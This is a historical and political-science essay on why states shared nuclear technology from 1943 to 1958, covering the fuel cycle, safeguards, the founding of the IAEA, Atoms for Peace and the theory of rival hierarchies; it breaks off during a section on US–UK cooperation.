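# How competing institutional hierarchies shape which states share nuclear technology

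## What nuclear technology is shared, who sets the rules, and what hierarchy means

Nuclear technology sharing is the transfer of nuclear materials, equipment and know-how from one state to another. The United States and the Soviet Union at first kept this knowledge secret, but in the 1950s both began to supply reactors, fuel and training abroad. Canada, France, West Germany and China later did the same. No supplier has treated all customers alike. Some states have bought reactors but been refused the plants that make bomb material, while others have received both or neither. Political scientists attribute part of this pattern to rivalry between blocs of states, each led by a dominant power, and part to rivalry within alliances and between the international bodies that write export rules. Since 2022 the United States has made comparable decisions about which countries may buy advanced AI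 chips.

### From uranium ore to bomb material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Mills near the mine turn the ore into an oxide. A large power reactor needs about 200 tonnes of this oxide a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, an industry guide. A conversion plant turns the oxide into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in fast cylinders called centrifuges, where the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. The plant stops when uranium-235 makes up 3 to 5 percent, the range for commercial fuel according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

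Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. The plutonium leaves the reactor mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically before anyone can use it in a weapon or new fuel. The steps from the mine to the used fuel make up the nuclear fuel cycle.

A bomb needs either separated plutonium or uranium enriched far beyond reactor fuel, usually to 90 percent or more. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, describes the difficulty of making these materials as the main technical barrier to a weapon. A power reactor does not remove that barrier, because its fresh fuel is too dilute and its plutonium sits in used fuel so radioactive that people can handle it only by remote control. Diplomats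 therefore treat enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive" technology and most of the rest of the fuel cycle as ordinary trade.

Enrichment is hard to police because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and most of it goes into reaching the first few percent of uranium-235. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while fuel enriched to 5 percent has 19, so making the fuel already removes most of the unwanted atoms. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimates that producing material for five weapons takes 19,464 SWU from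 natural uranium, 5,987 from 5 percent fuel and 561 from uranium at 60 percent. A site with 1,566 centrifuges would need 992, 305 or 29 days respectively. Such a site is tiny by commercial standards. Urenco, a European company, could perform 17.9 million SWU a year in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, so even starting from natural uranium would use only about 0.1 percent of its annual capacity.

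Reprocessing is the easier of the two techniques because it separates different elements rather than isotopes of one element, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) notes. The radiation still requires heavy shielding and remote handling. According to IPFM, plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons, though many in the nuclear industry once believed it contained too much of an isotope that can set the bomb off early. Even in a design as old as the Nagasaki bomb, such plutonium would explode with the force of at least 1,000 tons of TNT, and modern designs are insensitive to the isotope mixture.

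The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, counts all this material in "significant quantities". Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines one as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The 200 tonnes of oxide that feed a large reactor for a year are more than four fifths uranium, so they hold about 16 significant quantities of natural uranium. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, or 5,550 significant quantities, based on IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

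The two stocks also differ in how quickly a state could turn them into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three weeks to make finished bomb components from plutonium oxide, one to three months from plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium enriched to below 20 percent. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the processes.

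A significant quantity is a planning unit for inspectors, and a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb held 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the member states that Moore thinks already underfund it would have to pay for the extra inspections.

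Some analysts think power reactors pose a greater proliferation risk than this picture suggests. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a commissioner at the American regulator, called nuclear energy programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". NPEC, a Washington policy institute, argued in 2004 that light-water reactors, the most common kind, consume and produce large amounts of material that would help any state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make weapons. The Iran Watch figures support the point about fuel, since more than two thirds of the enrichment work has already been done on the fuel a state would divert. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that energy programmes raise a state's technical capacity but finds their link to actual weapons overstated, because an energy programme also makes a parallel weapons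 effort more likely to be noticed and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. The two arguments are compatible because Miller's concerns politics and NPEC's concerns materials.

### Civil help, sensitive technology and weapons help

Civil help covers power and research reactors, their fuel, and training for the people who run them. It usually takes place under a nuclear cooperation agreement, a treaty between supplier and customer that sets the conditions of trade. Transfers of sensitive technology give the customer the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Weapons help consists of bomb designs, test data, or fissile material meant for a weapon. A nuclear power can also station its own bombs on an ally's soil, which is the subject of Sechser's *Sharing the Bomb*. As long as the nuclear power's troops keep custody of the bombs, the ally gains protection but learns little about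 how to build them.

The IPFM country survey shows that Pakistan received both civil and sensitive nuclear help. Canada supplied one power reactor and China six. French and Belgian firms set up a pilot plant near Islamabad for separating plutonium. France also began a larger reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s but abandoned it under international pressure. The engineer A. Q. Khan smuggled centrifuge technology out of Europe, so Pakistan obtained it without any supplier deciding to share it.

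Some transfers fit more than one category. In two civil transfers, the United States supplied Israel with a research reactor that runs on weapon-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent, and sent Pakistan research-reactor fuel of the same grade. India made weapon-grade plutonium in CIRUS, a research reactor based on a Canadian design. Counts of nuclear transfers therefore depend partly on how researchers classify such cases.

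### Safeguards and the bodies that set the rules

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They can reveal a diversion but cannot physically prevent one. An item-specific agreement covers only the things it lists, such as one imported reactor and its fuel. Full-scope safeguards cover all the nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including plants it built itself. When IPFM surveyed Pakistan in 2022, the country's power and research reactors were open to inspectors, but its enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium-production reactors were not. Suppliers can sell to such a country only if they accept item-specific safeguards.

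Six bodies and agreements recur in the history of these rules. The last two are export-control regimes, which are groups of supplier states that apply common rules on what they may export and to whom.

| Body or agreement | Dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949–1994 | Western allies' committee for keeping strategic goods, nuclear items included, from communist states |
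| IAEA | Since 1957 | Promotes civil nuclear energy and applies safeguards |
| Euratom (European Atomic Energy Community) | Since 1958 | Develops civil nuclear energy in its European member states and runs its own safeguards there |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Recognises five nuclear-weapon states; the other members renounce the bomb and are promised civil technology |
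| Zangger Committee | First met 1971, list published 1974 | NPT members' list of exports that require IAEA safeguards |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | First met 1975, guidelines published 1978 | Suppliers' common export rules, later extended to goods with both nuclear and other uses |

The NPT creates a legal hierarchy among its members. Those without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States don't have to, but they have volunteered civil plants that the IAEA may choose to inspect. According to the IAEA, one motive for these offers was other countries' concern that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

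The ranking among the bodies themselves is less clear. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group set rules for nuclear exports and make IAEA safeguards a condition of supply. They therefore depend on the IAEA to check buyers, though it belongs to neither group and takes no part in their work.

### What hierarchy means

Theorists of international relations usually start from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above states. As Kenneth Waltz put it, "None is entitled to command; none is required to obey." In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) accepts that the system as a whole is anarchic but argues that each relationship within it need not be, so one state can have authority over another.

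In Lake's account, a dominant state provides order, above all protection from attack, and subordinate states comply with its wishes in return. They give up some of their freedom to decide, and they keep to the bargain as long as they prefer it to fending for themselves. Colonies and modern alliances differ in how much sovereignty the subordinate state has given up. In his 2009 book, *Hierarchy in International Relations*, Lake measures American authority over other countries by the presence of US military bases, links between currencies and dependence on trade. His 2007 article tests one consequence of the theory, which is that subordinate states should need to spend less on their own defence if they receive protection. Lake finds that states in hierarchical relationships do spend significantly less on defence as a share of GDP. This result is consistent with his theory, but also with the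 simpler explanation that a state with a strong ally saves money without granting that ally any right to command it.

That right separates hierarchy from mere inequality of power. A strong state can force or bribe a weak one, but the weak one stops complying when the pressure or the money stops. Under authority, the weaker state accepts that the stronger one is entitled to make certain demands. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a state is complying because it accepts another's authority or because it has been pressured or paid. France may have withdrawn from the Pakistani reprocessing plant because it respected American leadership or because it decided the sale would do it more harm than good, and only evidence about French reasoning could show which.

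International bodies can also form an institutional hierarchy, in which some accept another's right to set the rules. A group of suppliers does this when it adopts the IAEA's inspection standard as its own. Scholars of regime complexes, which are sets of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject, study this kind of hierarchy. It doesn't have to match the hierarchy of states, since a powerful government can lead one body and be outvoted in another.

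The word "hierarchy" has drawn complaints because it has so many uses. In *Beyond anarchy*, McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018) find five kinds of ranking under that label: status, position in the world economy, military strength, economic strength, and governance, in which one party has some authority over another. They argue that only governance contradicts the idea of anarchy, because Waltz's followers have always known that some states are richer and better armed than others.

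Lake's relations are governance relations, but McConaughey and colleagues fault him for placing them on a single scale from less control to more. They would also ask whether the centre offers every follower the same terms or bargains with each separately, how freely the central authority can act, and whether it draws its authority from the members or they draw theirs from it. The question about terms clearly matters in nuclear affairs, because the NPT puts the same basic obligations on all its members without nuclear weapons, whereas cooperation agreements differ from partner to partner. Researchers can measure many countries on Lake's scale and test predictions against it, which is much harder with the eight types of political organisation that his critics propose.

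If hierarchy means only that suppliers are stronger than their customers, nearly every reactor sale will seem to confirm it. Hierarchy helps explain nuclear trade when the subordinate state accepts a limit it could have refused, the dominant state gives something in return, and the relationship outlasts a single deal.

Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, apply the idea to two competing hierarchies, whose leaders shame each other in public, outbid each other, or agree on limits that protect them both. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) examines how supplier states understood what they were allowed to sell, to explain why Western governments transferred sensitive technology to Asian buyers in the 1970s while the danger was growing. A reactor leaves the receiving state with trained engineers and a growing store of plutonium in used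 fuel, and an enrichment plant can bring it within months of a bomb. Both studies try to explain why a state would give away technology that strengthens others, and why it chooses particular recipients, since commerce alone does not explain these decisions.

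## 1943 to 1957: from secrecy to rival offers of nuclear help

In 1943 the United States was reluctant to share its atomic research even with Britain, its closest wartime ally. By early 1957 it had negotiated 43 agreements to help other countries with nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union had promised research reactors to nine states. The two rivals had also worked together on the IAEA's statute. Colgan and Miller developed their theory of rival hierarchies to explain this reversal.

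### Secrecy between allies

British and American research into a uranium bomb began separately. British scientists were the first to conclude that a bomb would work, and they told the Americans, whose project had been moving slowly. The two sides exchanged data until January 1943. By then the American project was ahead and under army control, and its leaders tried to shut the British out. Brown's *The Origins of Non-Proliferation (Grand) Strategy* recounts that Britain protested and threatened to build a bomb alone. After a summer of difficult talks, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943.

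Under the agreement, Britain's best-qualified scientists went to Los Alamos and Berkeley, while others continued a smaller programme in Canada. Each government promised not to share information about the project with third parties without the other's consent. In return for access to the project, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. This exchange is close to the kind of bargain Lake describes.

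The two leaders also kept the project from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. Skorobogatov writes in the book review *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko trace the first signs of the later split with Moscow to that decision. Some insiders argued for openness. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt in July 1944 to confide in the Soviet Union, and Churchill objected sharply. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed a direct approach to Moscow and warned of "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". Truman did not take the advice. Fischer, a former IAEA official who wrote the agency's history, counts these as missed opportunities but doubts that Stalin would have accepted the offer.

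Congress then turned wartime secrecy into law with the McMahon Act of 1946, which banned the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed. The act made no exception for Britain, and few members of Congress knew that the Quebec Agreement existed. Brown thinks the law fitted an attitude that American officials had already shown during the wartime project. They saw cooperation with allies as a transaction in which the United States should gain more than it gave, while the British expected to share unless someone had a reason not to. The exposure of two spies on the British team, Alan Nunn May and later Klaus Fuchs, hardened the American view.

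The United States also tried to control the supply of uranium. With Britain and Canada, it ran a joint agency that for several years bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, including the output of the Belgian Congo. In October 1946 an American delegate at the United Nations suggested that countries outside the group would have to "pay the price of admission", by which he meant renouncing nuclear weapons. Under later nuclear agreements, countries similarly received supplies in return for restraint, but in 1946 the United States could offer no help with peaceful uses because its own law prohibited it.

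### The Baruch Plan and the end of the monopoly

While Congress debated the McMahon Act, the United States offered to stop making bombs and destroy its stock once a system of international control was working. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity and control the world's uranium. The idea came from a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had concluded that inspectors could not police nuclear industries under national control. Baruch added that the authority should be able to punish violators without any great power having a veto.

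Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months before discussing controls. The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

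Soviet records show that the debate was also a contest for foreign opinion. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he soon reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for including no international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed within two days. Public criticism, here from the Americans, had changed a superpower's stated policy seven years before Atoms for Peace. Stalin gave up little by agreeing. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

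A Soviet proposal of June 1947 went further. It described a system of reports and inspections much like the one in the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Western powers rejected it as inadequate.

The American monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet nuclear test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected the Soviets to take as long as 20 years. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, so secrecy had stopped neither the United States' main rival nor the ally it had cut off.

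### How one hierarchy can change another

In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller identify three ways competition between dominant states can change how each treats its followers.

**Competitive shaming** is public criticism of a rival to weaken its standing with its allies and with uncommitted states. Allies that come to see their leader as selfish or dangerous may stop doing what it wants, so the leader may change its conduct or offer them something to restore its reputation.

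**Outbidding** means offering better terms than a rival, such as more technology, cheaper technology or fewer conditions. A bidder may do this to win over new states, or only to keep its current followers from seeking help elsewhere.

**Inter-hierarchy cooperation** is agreement between rival leaders on limits that protect both. Competing for followers by offering nuclear help carries a special risk, because the technology can eventually make a follower independent. Both leaders may therefore prefer common rules to unrestrained competition.

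Colgan and Miller argue that Soviet shaming of the United States led to Atoms for Peace, that the Soviet Union responded with its own sharing programme, and that the two countries then created the IAEA to limit the danger to their own positions.

Historians can look for evidence of each step. If shaming mattered, American officials should have worried about how Soviet criticism affected other countries and designed their response with those countries in mind. If the Soviet Union was outbidding the United States, it should have helped states it wanted to keep or win over, on terms at least partly better than the American ones. If the superpowers cooperated to protect both hierarchies, their rules should have restricted recipients more than themselves, and the cooperation should have begun while they were still competing elsewhere.

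The article checks several observable implications in this one case and describes this as a probe of the argument's plausibility. Such a case study can show whether officials reasoned as the theory predicts and whether events happened in the order it predicts, but showing how often shaming works would require comparison with cases in which a dominant state ignored the criticism. The case is also not an independent test, since the theory was meant to explain these events.

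### The speech of December 1953

By 1953 the Soviet campaign against nuclear weapons had reached a large public. In 1950 a Soviet-backed peace movement had launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for an absolute ban, and its organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. The United States, the only country to have used the bomb, was the obvious target.

Eisenhower's speech began as a warning to Americans. A panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had advised the government to tell the public frankly about the arms race. Eisenhower asked C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, to draft the speech, and Jackson's first drafts described little except atomic destruction. According to Fischer, Eisenhower had a more hopeful idea in September 1953, that the nuclear powers should contribute bomb material to a common pool for peaceful use.

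On 8 December he presented it to the United Nations General Assembly. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would contribute uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and, above all, generating electricity in countries short of power. Contributions would start small, so the scheme could begin without the worldwide inspection system that negotiators had earlier failed to agree on.

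American officials later described the speech in terms that support the shaming argument. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential 1956 draft, credited the speech with helping to counteract the "considerable success" of the Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons. It also mentioned a genuine humanitarian wish to share the benefits of atomic energy and the hope of reducing the material available for bombs. In a secret 1957 progress report, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, wrote that the offer of peaceful help had made the American position on weapons and testing more acceptable in the non-communist world during three years of intense propaganda. They added that this effect "cannot be measured".

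Neither text was meant for the public, so neither was itself propaganda. But both describe the programme's achievements, and both were written two or more years after the decision by people with reason to present it as a success. They are better evidence that officials valued the effect on foreign opinion than that Soviet criticism caused the speech. Eisenhower's choice of Jackson is earlier evidence, because it put an expert in foreign opinion at the centre of the work before any programme existed.

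The timing is harder to explain by shaming alone. Molotov had accused the United States of protecting its monopoly in 1946, and the Stockholm Appeal dated from 1950, yet American law stayed the same throughout. By 1953, however, secrecy had become less valuable. Eisenhower said in the speech that the United States no longer had a monopoly and that other countries would eventually share its knowledge. Soviet criticism may have given Washington a reason to offer something to the world, but the Soviet and British bombs had left it with much less to lose by sharing.

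### The bidding begins

The pool depended on Soviet participation, but for most of 1954 Moscow refused to join unless governments first promised never to use nuclear weapons. The two sides also argued about who else should take part. Molotov wanted communist China among the five main powers, but John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, would not accept that Beijing had any special responsibility for world peace.

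In April 1954 Molotov objected that reactors that produce electricity also produce material for bombs, so a programme to spread them would increase the world's supply of that material. The Americans replied that safeguards could prevent diversion and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. Molotov was right about the physics, and his objection applied to reactor exports by either superpower, but within a year the Soviet Union was also offering reactors.

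Congress removed the legal barrier in August 1954. The new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and own reactors at home and allowed the government to supply other countries under agreements for cooperation. A partner had to guarantee that it would not use the help for weapons. In September Dulles told the General Assembly that the United States would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. He proposed an international scientific conference, promised a reactor school for foreign students and invited foreign doctors to study atomic techniques in American cancer hospitals.

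Moscow dropped its precondition in November. In January 1955 it announced that it would help China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and East Germany to build research reactors and particle accelerators, and it soon added Hungary and Bulgaria. Agreements with Yugoslavia and Egypt followed in 1956. The United States signed its first agreement under the new law, with Turkey, in June 1955. The Soviet government was responding to a plan the Americans had announced, but it named its first recipients before the United States had signed with any of its own. American officials' later description of "Soviet imitation" of their bilateral programme is therefore too simple.

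The historian David Holloway found that Soviet civil nuclear work began before Atoms for Peace, which then gave it more impetus. A government decree of May 1950 ordered research and design work on peaceful uses, and a small nuclear power station opened at Obninsk, near Moscow, in June 1954. American policy therefore cannot explain why the Soviet Union had civil technology to share, but it can help explain why Moscow started to share it. On Holloway's reading of Soviet records, the leadership did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy around the world.

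Representatives of 73 countries met in Geneva in August 1955 for the conference Dulles had proposed, chaired by the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha. The United States flew in a working research reactor and afterwards sold it to Switzerland. Scientists from both blocs presented work their governments had kept secret, including the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel, but uranium enrichment remained secret. The State Department and AEC called the conference the programme's greatest concrete accomplishment. It also released a large amount of sensitive knowledge when neither superpower had a system for checking how anyone would use it.

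By early 1957 the two programmes compared as follows.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 43 bilateral agreements, mainly with states in Europe, Asia and Latin America | China, six East European allies, Yugoslavia and Egypt |
| Main help | Research reactors, leased fuel and training | Research reactors, particle accelerators and training |
| Promised to the IAEA | 5,000 kg of enriched uranium | 50 kg of fissile material |
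| Controls on recipients | Safeguards clauses in its agreements | No formal controls on allies, as far as American officials could tell |

The American research agreements were modest. A typical one leased the partner up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. That is about 8 percent of the 75 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA now defines as a significant quantity for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Washington also offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor. It signed fewer agreements on power reactors, and Britain, Canada and Belgium were among the first partners. By February 1957 the United States had not shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched material to any one country, and its inspectors had not carried out any inspections abroad.

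The objectives the National Security Council set for the programme in March 1955 fit the hierarchy argument closely. They included keeping American leadership in peaceful atomic energy, promoting "cohesion within the free world" and forestalling Soviet exploitation of the field. When the State Department and AEC reviewed progress two years later, they worried that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, was reluctant to depend on the United States. Both countries, along with France and West Germany, seemed interested in sources of nuclear material that would leave them relatively free of American influence. The officials wanted political influence from these relationships, though a purely commercial supplier would also have worried about losing such customers. They hoped a planned nuclear centre in Asia would tie uncommitted countries to countries closer to Washington.

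The Soviet Union offered far less nuclear material than the United States, but its advantage was that its help came with fewer controls. Outside its own bloc, it offered only isotopes and training, except to Egypt and Yugoslavia, the clearest examples of Soviet bids for non-bloc states. American officials did not regard the Soviet offers as a serious challenge. Most of the recipients were already Soviet allies, so the programme did more to keep allies than to win them from the United States. China later received help with weapons as well.

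### Founding the IAEA

Negotiations on the new agency began without the Soviet Union. In 1954 the United States assembled a drafting group with Britain, Canada, France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. The members without advanced nuclear programmes were mostly uranium producers. The group had no member from Latin America, and its only members from Africa and Asia were white-ruled South Africa and Australia, which the Americans counted as part of Asia. Officials in Washington saw the problem but thought eight members were already too many for drafting.

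The Soviet Union moved towards the project during 1955. In July it offered its 50 kilograms but wanted an agency that would mainly advise members and register deals between them. In late August experts from six countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent diversion. Isidor Rabi, who led the American team, reported that the Soviet delegates showed no special enthusiasm for the agency or for inspection, but did not deny that effective control might be possible. On 1 October Moscow accepted an agency that would hold material itself and employ inspectors, provided that inspection respected the sovereignty of the receiving state. The State Department saw this as a radical change and thought the Geneva talks might have caused it.

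The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing while they cooperated. In its note, the Soviet Union proposed places on the first governing board for India, Indonesia, Egypt and Romania, three of which were uncommitted states whose support both sides wanted. It also asked for membership to be open to every state, which would have let in communist China. When Moscow suggested a meeting of experts, the Americans quickly sent out their own invitations to keep the Soviet Union from taking the initiative. They added India, Brazil, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia to the list.

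Pressure from future members was another reason for the enlargement. In the General Assembly debates of autumn 1955, many governments complained that the eight founders intended to write the rules and then ask everyone else to sign. The United States and its partners gave way and promised a conference open to all prospective members. The conference met in New York in 1956 and adopted the statute unanimously in October. The agency came into existence in July 1957.

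Developing countries received offers from both blocs, but they also helped shape the IAEA. The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the Developing World, and the Creation of the IAEA*, which reports research by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, describes the agency as the first major international organisation whose formation they influenced considerably. Roehrlich found that the Americans and Soviets sometimes understood each other strikingly well, while uranium producers and the future recipients of aid often opposed each other. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* says the recipients feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots".

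India led this opposition. Under the draft, the agency would inspect countries that received its help but not those that had built their nuclear industries themselves. Another dispute concerned the plutonium produced in a recipient's reactors. The final statute lets the recipient keep what it needs for research and for its reactors, and allows the agency to require it to deposit any excess with the agency. The governing board had seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which gave suppliers a strong position, and seats for each region of the world. South Africa took the seat for Africa and the Middle East because it was the most advanced country there, so the rules met a demand for regional representation while favouring a uranium producer.

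Superpower cooperation in writing these rules fits Colgan and Miller's third mechanism in one important respect. Inspection applied to projects the agency assisted, so the superpowers could help police other states without opening their own weapons plants. In *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, a review of Roehrlich's history of the agency, Reyes (2024) similarly concludes that the agency's design preserved the position of the great powers.

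The evidence that the Soviet Union shared this aim in 1957 is weaker. During the negotiations it supported India and other developing countries when they resisted safeguards. It gave an evasive answer when Washington asked whether it wanted common safeguards in bilateral agreements, and it did not appear to require them from its allies. According to Reyes, Roehrlich dates the Soviet change of position on safeguards to the early 1960s. American officials wrote that the two governments were cooperating "though probably not from the same motives". Moscow may have joined partly to restrain others, but it also wanted political influence, scientific contacts and a place to oppose American leadership.

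The agency did too little in its early years to settle the question. Fischer writes that in 1957 and for several years afterwards it had no safeguards system and nothing to safeguard. Suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States applied its own bilateral controls, Euratom ran a separate system from 1958, and some transfers came with no safeguards. The agreement meant to limit the risks of sharing therefore had little practical effect while the first reactors were being built.

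### Commerce, disarmament and domestic politics

Many of these events can also be explained without hierarchies. Propaganda is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the hierarchy explanation, because competitive shaming is itself a form of propaganda. The two explanations differ on what should follow a successful speech. If Washington had wanted only praise, it could have stopped after the General Assembly's warm response, but it rewrote its law and negotiated dozens of agreements. However, the State Department and AEC conceded that the first phase of the programme had been "political rather than technical", and the small quantities shipped by 1957 support this.

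The United States also had a commercial motive. Fischer reports that by 1953 American companies feared losing foreign markets to the British and Canadians. These main competitors were allies, which a theory of two opposing blocs does not explain. Commerce accounts well for the provisions of the 1954 act that opened the industry to private firms, and subsidised research reactors may have been a way to create future customers. But there was very little trade to protect in the 1950s. By early 1957 American companies operating abroad had proposed four power reactors, three in Latin America and one in the Philippines, and the government had not yet negotiated the agreements those sales required. Commerce also does not explain why the United States promised 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to an international agency.

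The disarmament explanation fits the original speech better. American planners feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the 100 largest American cities. They assumed that half of the Soviet bombs would reach their targets, so the Soviet Union would need 200. According to the lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), they expected it to have that many by mid-1954. A pool that took fissile material out of Soviet stocks could postpone that date, and equal contributions would favor the United States because its stock was larger. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

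This reasoning explains why he proposed a pool, but not why the programme continued after Moscow refused to contribute to it on a meaningful scale. By May 1954 American diplomats were telling the Soviet government that the proposal was not an arms control measure. From then on, most of the help went directly from the United States to its partners, and this did nothing to reduce Soviet stocks.

Domestic politics also explains part of the change. Americans were arguing about private and public ownership, the size of government and the freedom of scientists to exchange results. The Republican administration wanted private companies in the nuclear industry, and these companies could hardly develop reactors while so much of the information was secret. The administration therefore had reason to replace the McMahon Act whatever the Soviet Union did. But a purely domestic reform would have satisfied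 these pressures, so they do not explain the decision to train foreign engineers, lease fuel abroad and use both to hold the non-communist world together.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore explains the political purpose of American sharing better than it explains when sharing began. The agreements and the 1955 objectives support Colgan and Miller's account of the purpose. The end of the monopoly, the fear of a Soviet attack and pressure from industry matter at least as much for the timing, but they all arrived between 1949 and 1954, so their effects cannot be separated with the available evidence.

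## 1957 to 1970: the superpowers restrain their allies and write the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1957, less than three months after the IAEA was established, the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb. By August 1967, Soviet and American diplomats had drafted a treaty that would forbid such transfers. During that decade, both superpowers helped some allies more than others. The United States gave weapon designs to Britain but refused them to France, and it pressed West Germany not to acquire a bomb. The Soviet Union helped China work towards a bomb but made no similar offer to its allies in Eastern Europe.

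### Soviet help to China

The promise was part of a secret defence agreement that also covered missiles and the technical data for making bombs. Nikita Khrushchev had just survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him and wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that November. Soviet specialists helped China plan and equip an enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

Mao resisted Soviet leadership. In 1958 he rejected Soviet proposals for a shared naval radio station and a joint submarine fleet, which he took as attempts to control China. That August his artillery began shelling islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, which risked drawing the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China that it would not send the sample bomb, citing its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. It withdrew its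 specialists the following summer. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant without them, and China tested a uranium bomb in October 1964.

In Lake's terms, Moscow had given China the benefit without getting compliance in return, and it could not take back what Chinese engineers had already learned. Moscow controlled Eastern Europe more tightly. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) finds that only one of seven Warsaw Pact members, Romania, even considered getting nuclear weapons, compared with five of fourteen NATO allies.

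### American help to Britain and Euratom

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the United States more willing to pool military research with its allies. In July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own bombs. Only Britain met that condition. Under the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, signed the day after the amendment, the two countries exchanged weapon designs and Britain bought an American submarine reactor. A 1959 amendment to the agreement let Britain trade plutonium for American enriched uranium.

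Britain qualified for American help only because it had built a bomb during the years when American law denied it that help, so the new rule rewarded an ally for going ahead alone. But the help also made Britain dependent on the United States. Lanoszka notes that Britain, unlike France, cannot maintain its nuclear weapons without American technology.

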